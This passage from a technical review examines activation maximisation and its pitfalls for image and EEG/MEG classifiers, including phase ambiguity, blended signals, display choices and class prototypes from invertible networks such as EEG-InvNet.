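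The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees and does not show that most units behave as awkwardly as A and B. The participants who scored 72% or 82% with synthetic images clearly learned something from them. Like synthetic images, photographs from the very top of a unit's range reveal little about the middle of that range. That fits the sharp drop in accuracy that Zimmermann and colleagues found with both kinds of reference.

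The example also suggests that it would help to show inputs at intermediate activations as well. Unit A reaches 0.5 at a gloss of 0.75 and unit B at 0.25, so one additional image at half the maximum activation would distinguish them.

### Methods tuned until the pictures make sense

An essay published by Explainable Intelligent Systems raises a different objection, that researchers have partly optimised the images for human understanding. The program adjusts pixels to raise an activation, but researchers have also spent years adjusting the program. They try a regulariser, look at the results, and keep it if the images are easier to understand. The fact that people can make sense of the images is therefore weak evidence that the units themselves respond to things people would recognise.

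The essay compares this with a known problem in psychology. A researcher who tries many analyses of the same data and reports the one with a significant result has not really tested a hypothesis. Such exploration is useful if the researcher presents it as such. But to test whether a network's units are intelligible, researchers would have to decide how to make the images before seeing any of them.

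The clearest case is the suppression of high-frequency patterns. According to the essay, nobody has conclusively shown that natural images lack these patterns, so a classifier may use them on real photographs. An optimised image without them shows the most intelligible part of what a unit responds to, which may not be the most important.

The 2023 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues avoided part of this problem. They drew the units at random and chose the settings for each network by a fixed procedure, so nobody could select the most attractive results. They still used regularisers that earlier researchers had chosen by eye, but this should have helped the synthetic images, if anything, which makes the images' poor results more convincing.

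### Using an image as a hypothesis

Most of these objections are weaker if the image is only the start of an investigation. In a poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore and to generate hypotheses, but not to confirm them. The source of a hypothesis does not matter if the test is independent. For example, when Nguyen and colleagues edited the bird out of a photograph, the captioning network's response would have been good evidence even if the synthetic images that prompted the test had been misleading in every other way.

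Suppose that an optimised image for a hidden unit is full of glossy green skin. The hypothesis is that the unit responds to gloss and greenness together. A researcher can write down what this predicts before looking at more data:

- Among new photographs, glossy green objects activate the unit more than matt green ones and more than glossy red ones.
- Dulling the highlights on a green pepper lowers the activation more than an equally large change to the background.
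- Adding gloss to a matt green object, such as a cloth, raises the activation.

If the second prediction holds and the third fails, the unit may also need the shape of a pepper. The new photographs should span the unit's range of activations, because a hypothesis that works only for the few photographs that activate it most explains little of its usual behaviour. As with the cutting board, the researcher should choose the edits without using the classifier's gradient.

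This approach cannot reveal features that are missing from the image. If the search found only the green facet, every test may succeed while the researcher remains unaware that red peppers also activate the unit. A fooling circuit is worse because the researcher would test for doughnuts, find no effect, and learn nothing about feathers.

The usual remedy is to look at photographs alongside the synthetic images, as Geirhos and colleagues recommend. Photographs would expose both the missing red peppers and the feathers. But in the test with covered photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images worked no better than either kind alone. The result of Nanfack and colleagues also means that looking at both does not protect against someone who has deliberately altered the network.

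### A checklist for judging a published image

A reader can ask the following questions about an optimised image in a paper or report. Few publications will answer all of them, and the last three matter most if the image is used to support a claim about what the network does.

1. **How did the researchers choose the unit?** A random sample says more about the network than a selection of the clearest cases.
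2. **Did they fix the method and settings beforehand?** If not, look for the same unit at several settings. Anything that appears at only one of them may come from the regulariser.
3. **How many images are there, and from which starting points?** One image from noise can miss facets that starts from different groups of photographs would find.
4. **How strongly does the image activate the unit compared with real photographs?** An activation far above theirs means that the image lies outside the range in which training shaped the unit's behaviour. One far below means that the photographs contain something the image lacks.
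5. **Could a generator or a text prompt have supplied the content?** Look for the same feature in an image made with a different generator, or with none.
6. **Which photographs activate the unit strongly, moderately and hardly at all?** The top nine are not enough, especially if they all show one kind of object.
7. **Who supplied the network?** If its owner has something to hide, neither synthetic images nor top photographs are sufficient evidence.
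8. **Does the interpretation make a prediction that could fail?** "Responds to glossy green skin" does. "Captures the essence of a pepper" doesn't.
9. **Did the researchers test the prediction on new photographs?** The result should beat a simple rule, such as always choosing the photograph with the most prominent object, and not only random guessing.
10. **Did they change the feature in real photographs and measure the activation?** The effect should be larger than that of a comparable change elsewhere in the same photograph.

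## Optimising an EEG signal, and why the result is ambiguous

Activation maximisation works on an EEG classifier much as it does on an image classifier, except that the program changes a table of voltages instead of pixels. Two seconds of signal from 24 electrodes, at 128 samples a second, contain 6,144 numbers, far fewer than the 155,000 in a CaffeNet image. It is harder to work out which properties of the finished signal are necessary for the classification, and which come from the starting noise, the regulariser or a mixture of several recordings.

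### Priors for a table of voltages

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar in every direction, but neighbouring values in an EEG table are reliably similar only along a row, where the voltage at one electrode changes gradually from one sample to the next. Adjacent rows can come from distant electrodes. *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning* (van Putten, Olbrich and Arns, 2018) lists the electrodes for its 24-row input with F8, on the right side of the head, just before FC3, on the left. If the rows follow that order, a smoothing penalty designed for images would make these two signals more alike for no anatomical reason.

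Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021), in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, took their regularisers from image work. They started from random values and maximised the logit, using total variation, jitter and an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute voltages. They stopped after 400 iterations, when the result had almost stopped changing.

These regularisers affect a signal in different ways. The total variation penalty favours slow rhythms over fast ones of the same amplitude. A rhythm with an amplitude of 10 microvolts rises and falls by 20 microvolts in every cycle, so its total variation over one second is 400 microvolts at 10 Hz and 800 at 20 Hz. The L1 penalty treats both rhythms alike, but it pushes voltages that add little to the score towards zero. Jitter weakens any dependence on exact timing. At 128 samples a second, a shift of six samples moves a 10 Hz rhythm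 by almost half a cycle, so a signal that scores well only in one phase loses its advantage. If the program also shifts the rows, it moves activity from one electrode to another, and the classifier may have good reason to treat the two electrodes differently.

Kostas, Pang and Rudzicz (2019), in *Machine learning for MEG during speech tasks*, used a starting point closer to a real recording. They worked with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields from the brain's electrical activity. In MEG and EEG, power falls roughly as 1/f with frequency, so power at 20 Hz is about half that at 10 Hz. They started from random noise with this 1/f pattern, penalised the sum of the squared values, and ran the optimisation for up to 10,000 iterations.

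The starting noise sets where the search begins, but nothing in the objective keeps the signal's spectrum close to 1/f. Kostas and colleagues noticed odd high-frequency activity in their results and suggest also penalising departures from 1/f. Their update rule, as printed, multiplies the current signal as well as the gradient by the step size of 0.2, which would leave less than a thousandth of the starting noise after five steps. They probably meant to multiply only the gradient, as is usual.

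MACO fixes the strength of every wave in an image. Doing the same for an EEG signal would be a stricter prior, but a poor choice for many EEG classifiers, because they may use the strength of a rhythm to classify the signal.

### The same task with different rhythms

Two research teams used nearly the same network design to classify people's sex from two seconds of resting EEG, but their optimised signals pointed to different rhythms.

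Van Putten and colleagues trained a network on EEGs from 1,000 adults, and it classified 81% of 308 others correctly. They optimised an input for each filter in its six convolutional layers. The inputs for the first two layers looked like white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. From the third layer on, the strongest frequencies were all in the beta range, and in the last two layers the activity was concentrated at certain electrodes.

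Truong and colleagues used recordings from a paediatric research project, and their network correctly classified 85% of the people in the test as male or female. They optimised 20 signals for each class output, starting from a different random signal each time. The male signals had a clear peak at 7–8 Hz, at the upper end of the theta band, while the female signals did not.

The two findings can both be right, because brain rhythms change with age, and one team optimised hidden filters while the other optimised class outputs. But the regulariser may also have contributed to the difference between the findings. Total variation penalises a 20 Hz rhythm almost three times as much as a 7 Hz rhythm of the same amplitude. This penalty can't explain why only the male signals had a theta peak, since it was the same for both classes, but it could have suppressed a difference in beta.

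The total variation penalty seems to have had a visible effect on the first-layer results. In both networks, this layer's filters are only three time points wide. At the sampling rate van Putten and colleagues used, that is 23 milliseconds, less than half a cycle of a 20 Hz rhythm, so such a filter can hardly single out one frequency. Van Putten and colleagues describe no smoothing penalty and got flat spectra for this layer. Truong and colleagues, who used the penalty, got spectra that fell smoothly with frequency, as in real EEG. The penalty is the most likely reason for the difference, which means that a natural-looking spectrum can come from the regulariser alone.

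Both teams compared their results with real recordings. Van Putten and colleagues trained a logistic regression on beta power at all electrodes, and it reached 70%, compared with 81% for the network. Beta power therefore carries information about sex, but the network must have used something more, or combined the beta values in a way that logistic regression cannot. They call the beta pattern "enigmatic". Truong and colleagues found that male and female recordings did differ in the theta range (5–8 Hz), but also in the alpha band. The theta difference therefore exists in the data, but the network may not rely on it.

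Selecting the real recordings that score highest is not a safe substitute for optimisation. The highest-scoring female sample in Truong and colleagues' search contained strong drifts, probably from eye movements.

### Steady signals from a network that used the cue

An optimised signal can also leave out something important. In the study by Kostas and colleagues, children spoke a syllable, a sequence of syllables or a verb when a cue appeared 1.5 seconds into each 3.5-second trial. The network classified each child as under ten or not from a single trial, and it was right for 95% of trials from children it had not been trained on.

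The network combines the 151 MEG sensors into a set of components at each moment, then filters the components over time. The researchers optimised the component signals rather than the sensor signals. In the optimised signals for children under ten, most of the power lay below about 14 Hz, and in those for older children it lay between 15 and 22 Hz. The optimised signals were steady throughout, whereas real trials that the network classified confidently tended to change clearly after the cue.

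The steady signals could mean that the network only compared resting rhythms, which change with age. Kostas and colleagues tested this with recordings made before the tasks began, and the network classified 15 of 26 correctly. It classified 23 of 26 correctly when they used task trials with each child's average resting activity subtracted. Replacing part of a trial with noise also impaired classification more around the cue than at the ends. So the network did depend on activity around the cue, although the optimised signals did not show this.

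Repetition could explain this, as with the ostrich heads in optimised images. If a filter responds to a rhythm whenever it occurs and the later layers add up the responses, the score keeps rising as the rhythm fills more of the trial. The search would then tend to spread the rhythm beyond the half-second after the cue, even if real recordings contain it only there.

### Optimising the spectrum instead of the voltages

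Some classifiers take as input a spectrogram, which gives the power at each frequency and time. Dubreuil-Vall, Ruffini and Camprodon (2020), in *Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Networks Discriminate Adult ADHD From Healthy Individuals*, recorded EEG from 20 adults with ADHD and 20 without while they responded to the direction of an arrow surrounded by distracting arrows. Each spectrogram had 22 frequencies, 20 time points and 7 electrodes. The team trained 400 networks, one for every way of leaving out one person from each group, and on average the networks correctly classified 88% of the people left out.

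They then optimised spectrograms for both classes from random starts, using 30 steps for each, and averaged the results over the 400 networks. Compared with the healthy class, the ADHD class had more power at 3–7 Hz around 100 milliseconds after the arrow appeared, and less alpha power throughout. These averages looked very similar to the average spectrograms of the real recordings, which the researchers take as evidence that the networks had learned real differences between the groups.

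Power has no phase, so averaging spectrograms does not cancel a rhythm. But the average can hide disagreement between networks. If half relied on the slow rhythms and the other half on alpha, the average would show both differences, though no network used both. Agreement between the 400 networks would also be weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two share at least 36 of their 38 training participants.

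An optimised spectrogram may not correspond to any possible signal. One cycle at 3 Hz lasts a third of a second, while the columns are about 40 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring columns at that frequency cover largely the same stretch of signal. But the optimisation can raise one column and leave the next unchanged.

The resemblance to real recordings also can't show why the groups differ. The people with ADHD averaged 44 years old and the others 30. Dubreuil-Vall and colleagues gave more weight in training to participants whose age was unusual for their group, and the accuracy stayed the same. They conclude that age was not responsible, but the networks could have kept the same accuracy while still using rhythms that change with age.

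Ellis, Eslampanah Sendi and colleagues (2021) combined the two kinds of input in *A Novel Activation Maximization-based Approach for Insight into Electrophysiology Classifiers*. Their classifier assigned raw EEG to sleep stages, but their program adjusted a sample's spectrum instead of its individual voltages, producing a signal for each stage. The signals showed rhythms known from those stages, and the one for wakefulness suggested that the classifier may have relied on eye and body movements. Ellis, Miller and Calhoun (2022) point out in *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features* that this method does not show how much each waveform in the signal matters.

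### Are these methods limited to short samples from one electrode?

Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues (2024) write in *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures* that activation maximisation generally works best with very short samples and that nobody had yet extended it from one EEG channel to several.

The claim about channels is wrong, because by 2021 two teams had optimised raw 24-channel EEG inputs to study sex classification. Dubreuil-Vall and colleagues had also optimised seven-channel spectrograms, and Kostas and colleagues had applied the method to a network for 151 MEG sensors.

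The part about length has some support. The 2024 article cites two studies of networks that recognise human activities from acceleration sensors rather than EEG. According to the 2022 article, those networks took inputs of around 30 time points, and the 2021 study found that the approach did not carry over well to the lengths used in EEG. A 30-second sleep recording at 100 samples a second has 3,000 time points.

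The sex classifiers took 2-second samples, which were 256 time points long in van Putten and colleagues' study, and the MEG trials had about 700 points. The optimisation therefore runs on samples much longer than 30 points. However, the researchers drew their main conclusions from the frequencies and electrodes involved, and hardly interpreted the waveforms. If "works" means producing a waveform that a person can interpret, these studies do not refute the claim about length.

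### Why the phase is arbitrary

The examples from here on are illustrative calculations, not results from the studies. Suppose that a unit measures only the power of a 10 Hz rhythm at one electrode. It compares the signal x(t) with a cosine and a sine at that frequency:

c = average of x(t) · cos(2π · 10t)

s = average of x(t) · sin(2π · 10t)

activation = c² + s²

A rhythm with amplitude A and phase φ is x(t) = A · cos(2π · 10t + φ). Over whole cycles, c is (A/2) · cos φ and s is −(A/2) · sin φ, so the activation is A²/4 for every φ. The best inputs therefore form a continuous ring, with one for each phase, whereas red and green peppers gave a unit at most two separate peaks.

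The gradient points in the direction (2c, 2s), straight outwards from zero rather than around this ring, so each step strengthens the rhythm and keeps its phase. The finished signal therefore has the same phase at 10 Hz as the starting noise. A viewer may see a peak exactly 40 milliseconds after the signal begins, but different starting noise would have put the peak elsewhere.

Averaging several results makes this worse, because two rhythms in opposite phase cancel completely. Each result can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of its phase. If the directions are random and independent, the average of N arrows has a mean squared length of 1/N, because the dot products of different arrows average to zero. The root-mean-square amplitude of the average is therefore 1/√N of a single result's amplitude, which is 10% for 100 results and 22% for 20. The average waveform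 could be almost flat even though every result contains a strong rhythm. Truong and colleagues avoided this by computing the power spectrum of each of their 20 signals and averaging the spectra.

The phase difference between electrodes can matter. A unit might measure the power of the difference between two electrodes' signals. It would then respond most when their rhythms are in opposite phase, because the difference is twice as large as either rhythm. Each run would end with the rhythms 180° apart, but the phase of each rhythm would still vary from run to run, so the average waveform would be nearly flat at both electrodes. Researchers should therefore measure the phase difference in each result before averaging.

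Changing the phases of a finished signal can show which of them the classifier uses:

- Shift the 10 Hz rhythm by the same part of a cycle at every electrode. If the score stays the same, the absolute phase is arbitrary.
- Shift it by a different amount at each electrode. If the score falls only now, the classifier depends on phase differences between electrodes.

Optimisation may be unnecessary for a filter in the first layer. In *Retrieving Filter Spectra in CNN for Explainable Sleep Stage Classification*, Goerttler, Wang and colleagues examine a sleep-staging network itself to find which frequencies it selects. This method has no starting noise to distort the result, but a list of frequencies leaves out any waveform shape that the layer may also detect.

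### Two rhythms at once

Suppose that some people in a class have a 10 Hz rhythm and others an 11 Hz rhythm, and that the classifier accepts either. An optimised signal with equal amounts of both is

cos(2π · 10t) + cos(2π · 11t) = 2 · cos(πt) · cos(2π · 10.5t)

The right-hand side is a 10.5 Hz rhythm whose amplitude changes with the size of cos(πt). It swells and fades once a second, as the two rhythms drift in and out of step. Neither group's rhythm does this. Someone looking at the trace would probably conclude that the classifier responds to bursts.

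Whether the search produces this mixture depends on how the classifier combines the evidence. If the score is the sum of the two amplitudes, the search moves towards the even mixture, as it did with red and green peppers. If the score is the total power and the search also limits that power, every mixture at the limit scores the same, so the starting noise largely determines the proportions.

A fine enough spectrum can distinguish this mixture from a single rhythm that really swells and fades. The mixture has peaks at 10 and 11 Hz, while a 10.5 Hz rhythm whose amplitude follows 1 + cos(2πt) has peaks at 9.5, 10.5 and 11.5 Hz. But telling these peaks apart requires a window of a few seconds, and the optimised signals for sex classification lasted only two seconds.

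### Events that never occurred together

Two events at different times, or latencies, can combine in a similar way. Suppose some patients show a wave at the front of the head 100 milliseconds after a cue, others show one at the back at 300 milliseconds, and the score adds up the evidence from both. An optimised signal would then contain both waves and look like a response that travels from front to back, although no patient has both.

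Such events merge more easily than two kinds of pepper, because they don't compete for the same part of the input. With the usual penalty on squared values, the objective is

a + b − λ(a² + b²)

where a and b are the strengths of the two waves. The best value is 1/(2λ) for each, whatever the other one is. Including the second wave therefore doesn't weaken the first at all, and it doubles the value of the objective.

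If the classifier needs only one wave and responds to it at any time, the wave's latency is as arbitrary as the phase of a rhythm. Suppose each run places one 100-millisecond wave at a random point in a two-second signal. At a typical moment only about 5% of the runs have a wave, so the average of many runs is a nearly flat line at about a twentieth of the wave's height.

### Why a merged signal can look normal

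People can see without training that a picture with a turtle's body and a diver's goggles doesn't show a real animal, because they know which parts belong together. They also know that solid objects hide what is behind them, so two photographs added together look like a double exposure.

EEG has no such warning sign, because every electrode records a sum of voltages from many sources in the brain. Adding two real recordings gives another sum of the same kind. The result may never occur in any person, but it breaks no obvious rule about what a recording can look like.

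Experts can recognise eye movements and seizures in an EEG, and could reject a signal that contains an impossible jump. But that knowledge doesn't help much when the classes look alike. Van Putten and colleagues show 16 short recordings from men and women and report no visible pattern distinct to either sex. Someone who cannot tell the classes apart also cannot tell whether an optimised signal has combined several members of one class.

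Counting how often patterns occur together in real recordings is a better way to check for a blend than inspecting the optimised signal by eye. Suppose the signal contains slow waves at the front and fast waves at the back, and each pattern occurs in 30% of real recordings of that class. If the patterns were independent, about 90 out of 1,000 recordings would contain both. If only two do, the signal is probably a blend. The researcher has to define both patterns first, and the check will miss a blend of properties that nobody thought to measure.

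### Waveforms, spectra and scalp maps

Every way of displaying an optimised signal hides some of these ambiguities and makes others visible.

| Display | What it makes clear | What it discards or obscures |
|---|---|---|
| Waveforms at every electrode | The shape and order of events, and phase differences | Shows one arbitrary phase as if it mattered; overlapping rhythms are hard to separate |
| Power spectrum | Which rhythms are strong over the whole signal | Phase, order and latency |
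| Spectrogram | Roughly when each rhythm is strong | Phase; either close frequencies or exact timing, depending on the window |
| Static scalp map | Which electrodes are involved | Everything about time, if it averages over the whole signal |
| Moving scalp map | Where activity is at each moment | Separate rhythms are hard to see; different phases can look like movement |

A spectrogram can show time or frequency precisely, but not both. Kostas and colleagues used windows of 64 samples at 200 samples a second, or about a third of a second, so they could only distinguish frequencies at least about 3 Hz apart. The mixture of 10 and 11 Hz would appear as one band that swells and fades, and a viewer would misread it just as they would the waveform. Longer windows would separate the two rhythms but blur the timing of brief events.

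A static map of the scalp can discard even more. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) maps real recordings rather than optimised ones. It multiplies each voltage by the gradient at that point, then averages the products over time and over all correctly classified samples, leaving one number per electrode. Positive and negative products can cancel. If an electrode's products average +1 in the first half of each recording and −1 in the second half, its final value is 0, the same as for an electrode that has no effect on the network's output.

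Truong and colleagues therefore also made moving scalp maps of their optimised signals. In their example, theta activity starts at the front of the head and later appears at the back. A moving map would show this change, but an average spectrum would show only that theta occurred in both places. They print a few frames but base their conclusions on the spectra.

A film can show whether two regions of an optimised signal are active together or in turn, but not whether any real recording contains that sequence. The false front-to-back movement in the earlier example would therefore look convincing. A film also doesn't show where the sources are inside the brain, because one source affects many electrodes.

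Even the movement may be an illusion. Suppose the front of the head has a steady 10 Hz rhythm and the back a steady 11 Hz rhythm, starting in phase. For the first half-second the back is ahead, so its peaks come slightly before those at the front and waves seem to travel forwards. For the next half-second the front is effectively ahead and the waves seem to travel backwards, though nothing has moved in either direction. A film of the power in each band, instead of the voltage, would show two regions with constant activity.

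The researcher can test whether the classifier uses the order of the two events in the optimised signal by swapping their times and measuring the score again. If the score hardly changes, the classifier does not use their order. If it falls, the classifier may depend on the order, or on each event occurring at its own time after the cue. Moving both events later by the same amount helps to separate these cases, because it changes the times but keeps the order.

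## Prototypes and edited recordings for EEG classifiers

Searching for the EEG signal that a classifier scores highest can lead to one that no brain produces, and few viewers would notice. Two kinds of method stay closer to real recordings. One uses a classifier that also learns what the recordings of each class look like, so researchers can read a typical signal for a class, called a *class prototype*, directly from the model. The other changes a real recording until the classifier gives it a different label.

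Schirrmeister and Ball (2025), in *New avenues for understanding what deep networks learn from EEG*, applied the first approach to a classifier that separates normal from pathological EEGs. They then checked a surprising feature of their prototypes against the recordings.

### A network that runs backwards

An ordinary classifier discards information. Many different recordings give the same output, so the recording can't be calculated from the output. An *invertible network* outputs as many numbers as it takes in, and each of its layers can be undone exactly.

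The main building block is the *coupling layer*. It splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and adds to the first part a quantity that depends only on the second:

y₁ = x₁ + f(x₂)

y₂ = x₂

To run the layer backwards, the program subtracts the same quantity:

x₁ = y₁ − f(y₂)

x₂ = y₂

Suppose the voltage at one electrode is 4 microvolts at one sample and 2 at the next. The network represents this pair by its mean, x₁ = 3, and its difference, x₂ = 2. If f squares its input, the forward pass gives y₁ = x₁ + f(x₂) = 3 + 4 = 7 and y₂ = x₂ = 2. To reverse this, the network computes f(2) = 4 again and subtracts it from y₁, which gives x₁ = 7 − 4 = 3. The mean of 3 and the difference of 2 then give back the voltages 4 and 2.

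The function f does not need an inverse, because the coupling layer applies it to the same unchanged number in both directions. Squaring would work, for example, even though 2 and −2 both give 4. So f can be an ordinary small neural network, here one with two convolutional layers. A coupling layer changes only x₁, so the full network also mixes its channels between coupling layers with an invertible matrix. Schirrmeister and Ball stacked twelve such blocks into a network called EEG-InvNet.

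### One Gaussian for each class

EEG-InvNet turns a recording x into a list of numbers z, its latent code. Training shapes the network so that the codes of each class follow a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, with a separate mean for each class. The probability density of a recording is then

p(x | class) = p(z | class) · |det ∂z/∂x|

The last factor corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the data. For example, if the network halves a value, the codes lie twice as close together and the factor is 0.5. Without this correction, the network could make every training recording look probable by squeezing all the codes into a tiny space.

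To classify a recording, the program divides the recording's density under one class by the sum of its densities under both. The correction factor is the same for both classes and cancels, so the decision depends only on where the recording's code lies relative to the two Gaussians. Mapping the mean of a class's Gaussian back to a recording gives the class prototype.

A prototype differs from the signal that activation maximisation would find. For example, a latent code might be a single number with a healthy mean of 1, a pathological mean of −1, and a standard deviation of 1 for both classes. At the healthy mean, the probability of "healthy" is 88%. At a code of 3 it is 99.8%, although few healthy recordings have codes that high. A search for the highest class score would therefore keep moving past the mean, whereas the prototype stays at the mean, where healthy codes are most likely under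 the model.

The coupling layers in EEG-InvNet only add to their inputs, and its other layers stretch every input by the same factor, so the prototype is the most probable recording under the model. But the most probable point can be atypical, as with the flat grey image in the earlier example of grainy noise. These codes have 2,688 dimensions, and in a Gaussian of that size nearly all samples lie about 52 standard deviations (the square root of 2,688) from the mean. If the model fits the data well, no real recording has a code near the prototype's.

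A prototype can also blend different diseases. The pathological class includes epilepsy, stroke and Alzheimer's disease, all modelled by a single Gaussian. If the codes of one group of patients lie around 1 in some direction and those of another around −1, the mean is 0, and inverting it may give a signal that neither group produces. Training discourages such gaps, because a single Gaussian fits two separate clusters badly, but it doesn't make the point between two diseases medically meaningful. Schirrmeister and Ball suggest producing several prototypes per class in future work.

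### The recordings and the accuracy

The data came from the Temple University Hospital Abnormal Corpus, a collection of 2,993 clinical EEGs recorded between 2002 and 2017. Each lasts about 20 minutes and is labelled normal or pathological based on the medical report. The researchers discarded the first minute of each recording, which often contains artefacts, and kept the next two minutes. They reduced the sampling rate to 64 Hz and cut the signal into two-second windows. Each window contains 2,688 numbers, from 21 electrodes at 128 time points.

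A network trained only to model the recordings may classify them poorly. *Invertible Networks*, a chapter of Schirrmeister's thesis, explains this by counting bits. At one bit per number, describing a window takes at least 2,688 bits, and knowing which of two classes it belongs to reduces that by only about one bit. Two training runs of the same network typically differ by far more than one bit. EEG-InvNet therefore trains on the classification error as well, and gives the modelling term a weight of 1/2,688.

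EEG-InvNet classified 85.5% of the test recordings correctly. For ordinary convolutional networks, *Understanding Pathology Decoding With Invertible Networks*, another chapter of the thesis, lists accuracies between 83.4% and 86.2%. The test set has 276 recordings, so the standard error of each figure is about two percentage points, and the differences are too small to rank the networks reliably. But invertibility does not seem to have reduced the network's accuracy much, as it did in an earlier version by the same two researchers. In *Deep Invertible Networks for EEG-based brain-signal decoding* (2019), that version distinguished right-hand movements from rest with 82.9% accuracy, while ordinary networks reached about 93%.

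### What the two prototypes showed

The healthy prototype had a stronger alpha rhythm than the pathological one at O1, an electrode at the back of the head. This difference is well known. The prototypes also had a less expected difference in average voltage at the forehead electrodes FP1 and FP2, where one trace lay clearly above the other.

Schirrmeister and Ball warn against reading such features one by one. Suppose a prototype has strong alpha at two electrodes, with strengths a = 1 and b = 1. Three quite different rules give it the same score:

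| Rule for the score | Both electrodes | First only | Second only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/2, where each electrode helps by itself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a · b, where only the combination counts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, where the first electrode is irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The prototype supplies only the first column. Telling the rules apart takes signals in which one rhythm is present without the other.

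The third rule matters more here than with activation maximisation, which usually adds a rhythm only if it raises the score. A prototype contains whatever is typical of its class, including activity common to both classes. Comparing the two prototypes removes some of this shared activity, but the classifier may hardly use some of the differences that remain.

### Optimising one electrode at a time

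To find features that matter separately, Schirrmeister and Ball optimised a signal for one electrode while the other 20 carried real signals from the training set. The optimised signal x* had to look probable for the class and also make the network choose that class, whatever the other electrodes were doing. An exact calculation would cover every possible signal at those electrodes. The program approximates it by averaging over samples:

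p(x* | class) ≈ (1/n) · Σ p(sample with x* at the chosen electrode | class)

A few samples can dominate such an average. If the log densities of two samples differ by 10, the more probable one counts about 22,000 times as much. For the classification part of the objective, the program therefore divides the log densities by a temperature, a number the network learned in training. A temperature of 10 would reduce the ratio to 2.7.

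The final signals, checked against more than 10,000 samples, were easier to interpret than the full prototypes. Those for the pathological class had large slow waves at T3 and T4, over the temples, where slowing is a known sign of disease. The 2017 study of EEG pathology described in the first section had found the same regions by altering the amplitudes of real recordings. Signals for the healthy class often contained alpha activity, for example at C4 and T6 on the right side of the head. The difference in average voltage at FP1 and FP2 reappeared.

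This method cannot reveal relations between electrodes, such as two rhythms that keep a fixed phase difference. Suppose the evidence for a class is the time average of x(t) · y(t), where x and y are the signals at two electrodes. If both are 10 Hz rhythms with amplitudes A and B, the evidence is (A · B/2) · cos(phase difference). The sampled signals at the second electrode have all possible phases, so positive and negative evidence cancel across the samples, and no signal at the first electrode raises the average evidence. The same is true with the electrodes swapped, so the search would find nothing at either one, even though the classifier relies entirely on synchrony.

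At several electrodes, the search found no signal that clearly indicated a class. The 2025 paper concludes that the network had not learned strong features specific to those electrodes. The thesis chapter adds that this would be expected if the network uses synchrony between electrodes. Optimising two electrodes together could test this, though 21 electrodes give 210 pairs to test.

The combined inputs are also unnatural. Nearby electrodes pick up much of the same activity, so a large slow wave at T3 would normally appear in weaker form at the electrodes around it. When the signals at those electrodes come from someone else's recording, the wave appears at T3 alone. The network may never have been trained on such an input, and its response may be a poor guide to how it treats a real patient's slow waves.

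### A copy small enough to display

Schirrmeister and Ball also trained a much smaller network, EEG-CosNet, to imitate EEG-InvNet. It learned from the larger network's probabilities instead of the original labels, and it has only 64 filters. Each filter works in three steps:

1. It combines the 21 electrodes into one signal, using a fixed weight for each.
2. It slides a one-second waveform along this signal and computes the cosine similarity at each position, ignoring the sign.
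3. It averages these similarities over the window.

A weighted sum of the 64 averages then gives the probability that the recording is pathological.

The averaging largely removes the problem of arbitrary phase. If the signal and the waveform are both 10 Hz rhythms, their similarity varies between −1 and 1 as the waveform slides along the signal. The absolute value of this similarity averages about 0.64 whatever the signal's phase. The phase of the displayed waveform is therefore also meaningless, but the display shows its frequency and shape correctly.

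Cosine similarity also ignores amplitude. The signals (3, −3) and (30, −30) both have a similarity of 1 to the two-point waveform (1, −1). EEG-CosNet can therefore detect a slow wave that stands out from the other activity in the combined signal, but not one that is larger than usual only because the whole signal is.

The electrode weights need a correction before anyone reads them as a map. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal plus noise, and a second records only the same noise. The best filter has the weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second electrode removes the noise. A map of these weights would suggest that the second electrode carries the signal. Schirrmeister and Ball's remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the electrodes, which measures how they vary together. If the signal and the noise both have a variance of 1, the calculation is

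(2 · 1 + 1 · (−1), 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1)) = (1, 0)

The corrected map correctly places the signal at the first electrode only.

On the test set, EEG-CosNet gave the same label as EEG-InvNet in 88.8% of cases and the correct label in 82.6%. If the two networks made their mistakes independently, they would agree about 73% of the time, because both are usually right. The actual agreement is well above that, but any two networks tend to fail on the same difficult recordings. A better baseline would be how often two networks agree when neither has learned from the other.

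The two networks differed in 11.2% of cases. With only two labels, exactly one network is right whenever they differ, so the larger network alone must have been right in about 7% of all cases and the smaller one alone in about 4%. The researchers attribute the gap in accuracy to features or interactions that the small network cannot represent. Overall amplitude and synchrony between electrodes are two candidates.

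The filters most associated with healthy recordings had regular waveforms in the alpha and beta ranges. Those associated with pathology were slower or less regular. Because EEG-CosNet classifies recordings by itself, its accuracy, unlike a prototype, supports the claim that these patterns are enough for fairly good classification. It is less certain whether EEG-InvNet uses the same patterns.

### Following a slow signal back to the recordings

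The different voltage levels at FP1 and FP2 had no obvious explanation. A two-second window holds one cycle at 0.5 Hz, so slower activity appears in it mainly as an offset or a drift. The prototypes therefore suggested the hypothesis that activity at or below 0.5 Hz, which EEG studies rarely examine separately, differs between healthy and pathological recordings.

There was reason to doubt this, because the 2019 hand-movement prototypes had also shown unexpected baseline differences, in a completely different task. Prototypes may be prone to such differences. If an invertible network were linear, its prototype for a class would be the average of that class's recordings. Rhythms with random phases would cancel in that average, while any consistent offset would remain. EEG-InvNet is not linear, and its prototypes do contain rhythms, but it could still exaggerate offsets for this reason.

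Schirrmeister and Ball first removed everything above 0.5 Hz, from the full recordings and then again from each window, and trained new classifiers on what was left. EEG-InvNet reached 75.4% accuracy on the test recordings, and EEG-CosNet reached 75.0%. Normal and pathological recordings are almost equally common in the collection, so guessing would be right about half the time.

A much simpler model also reached 75.4%. It describes each electrode by the sum of the voltages in the window and the cosine and sine parts of the 0.5 Hz wave, which makes 63 numbers per window instead of 2,688. The model fits a mixture of eight Gaussians to these numbers and learns how strongly each Gaussian belongs to each class. This gives several patterns per class, while EEG-InvNet gives one prototype. The patterns associated with healthy recordings had strong activity at the front of the head, and the pathological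 ones often involved the temples.

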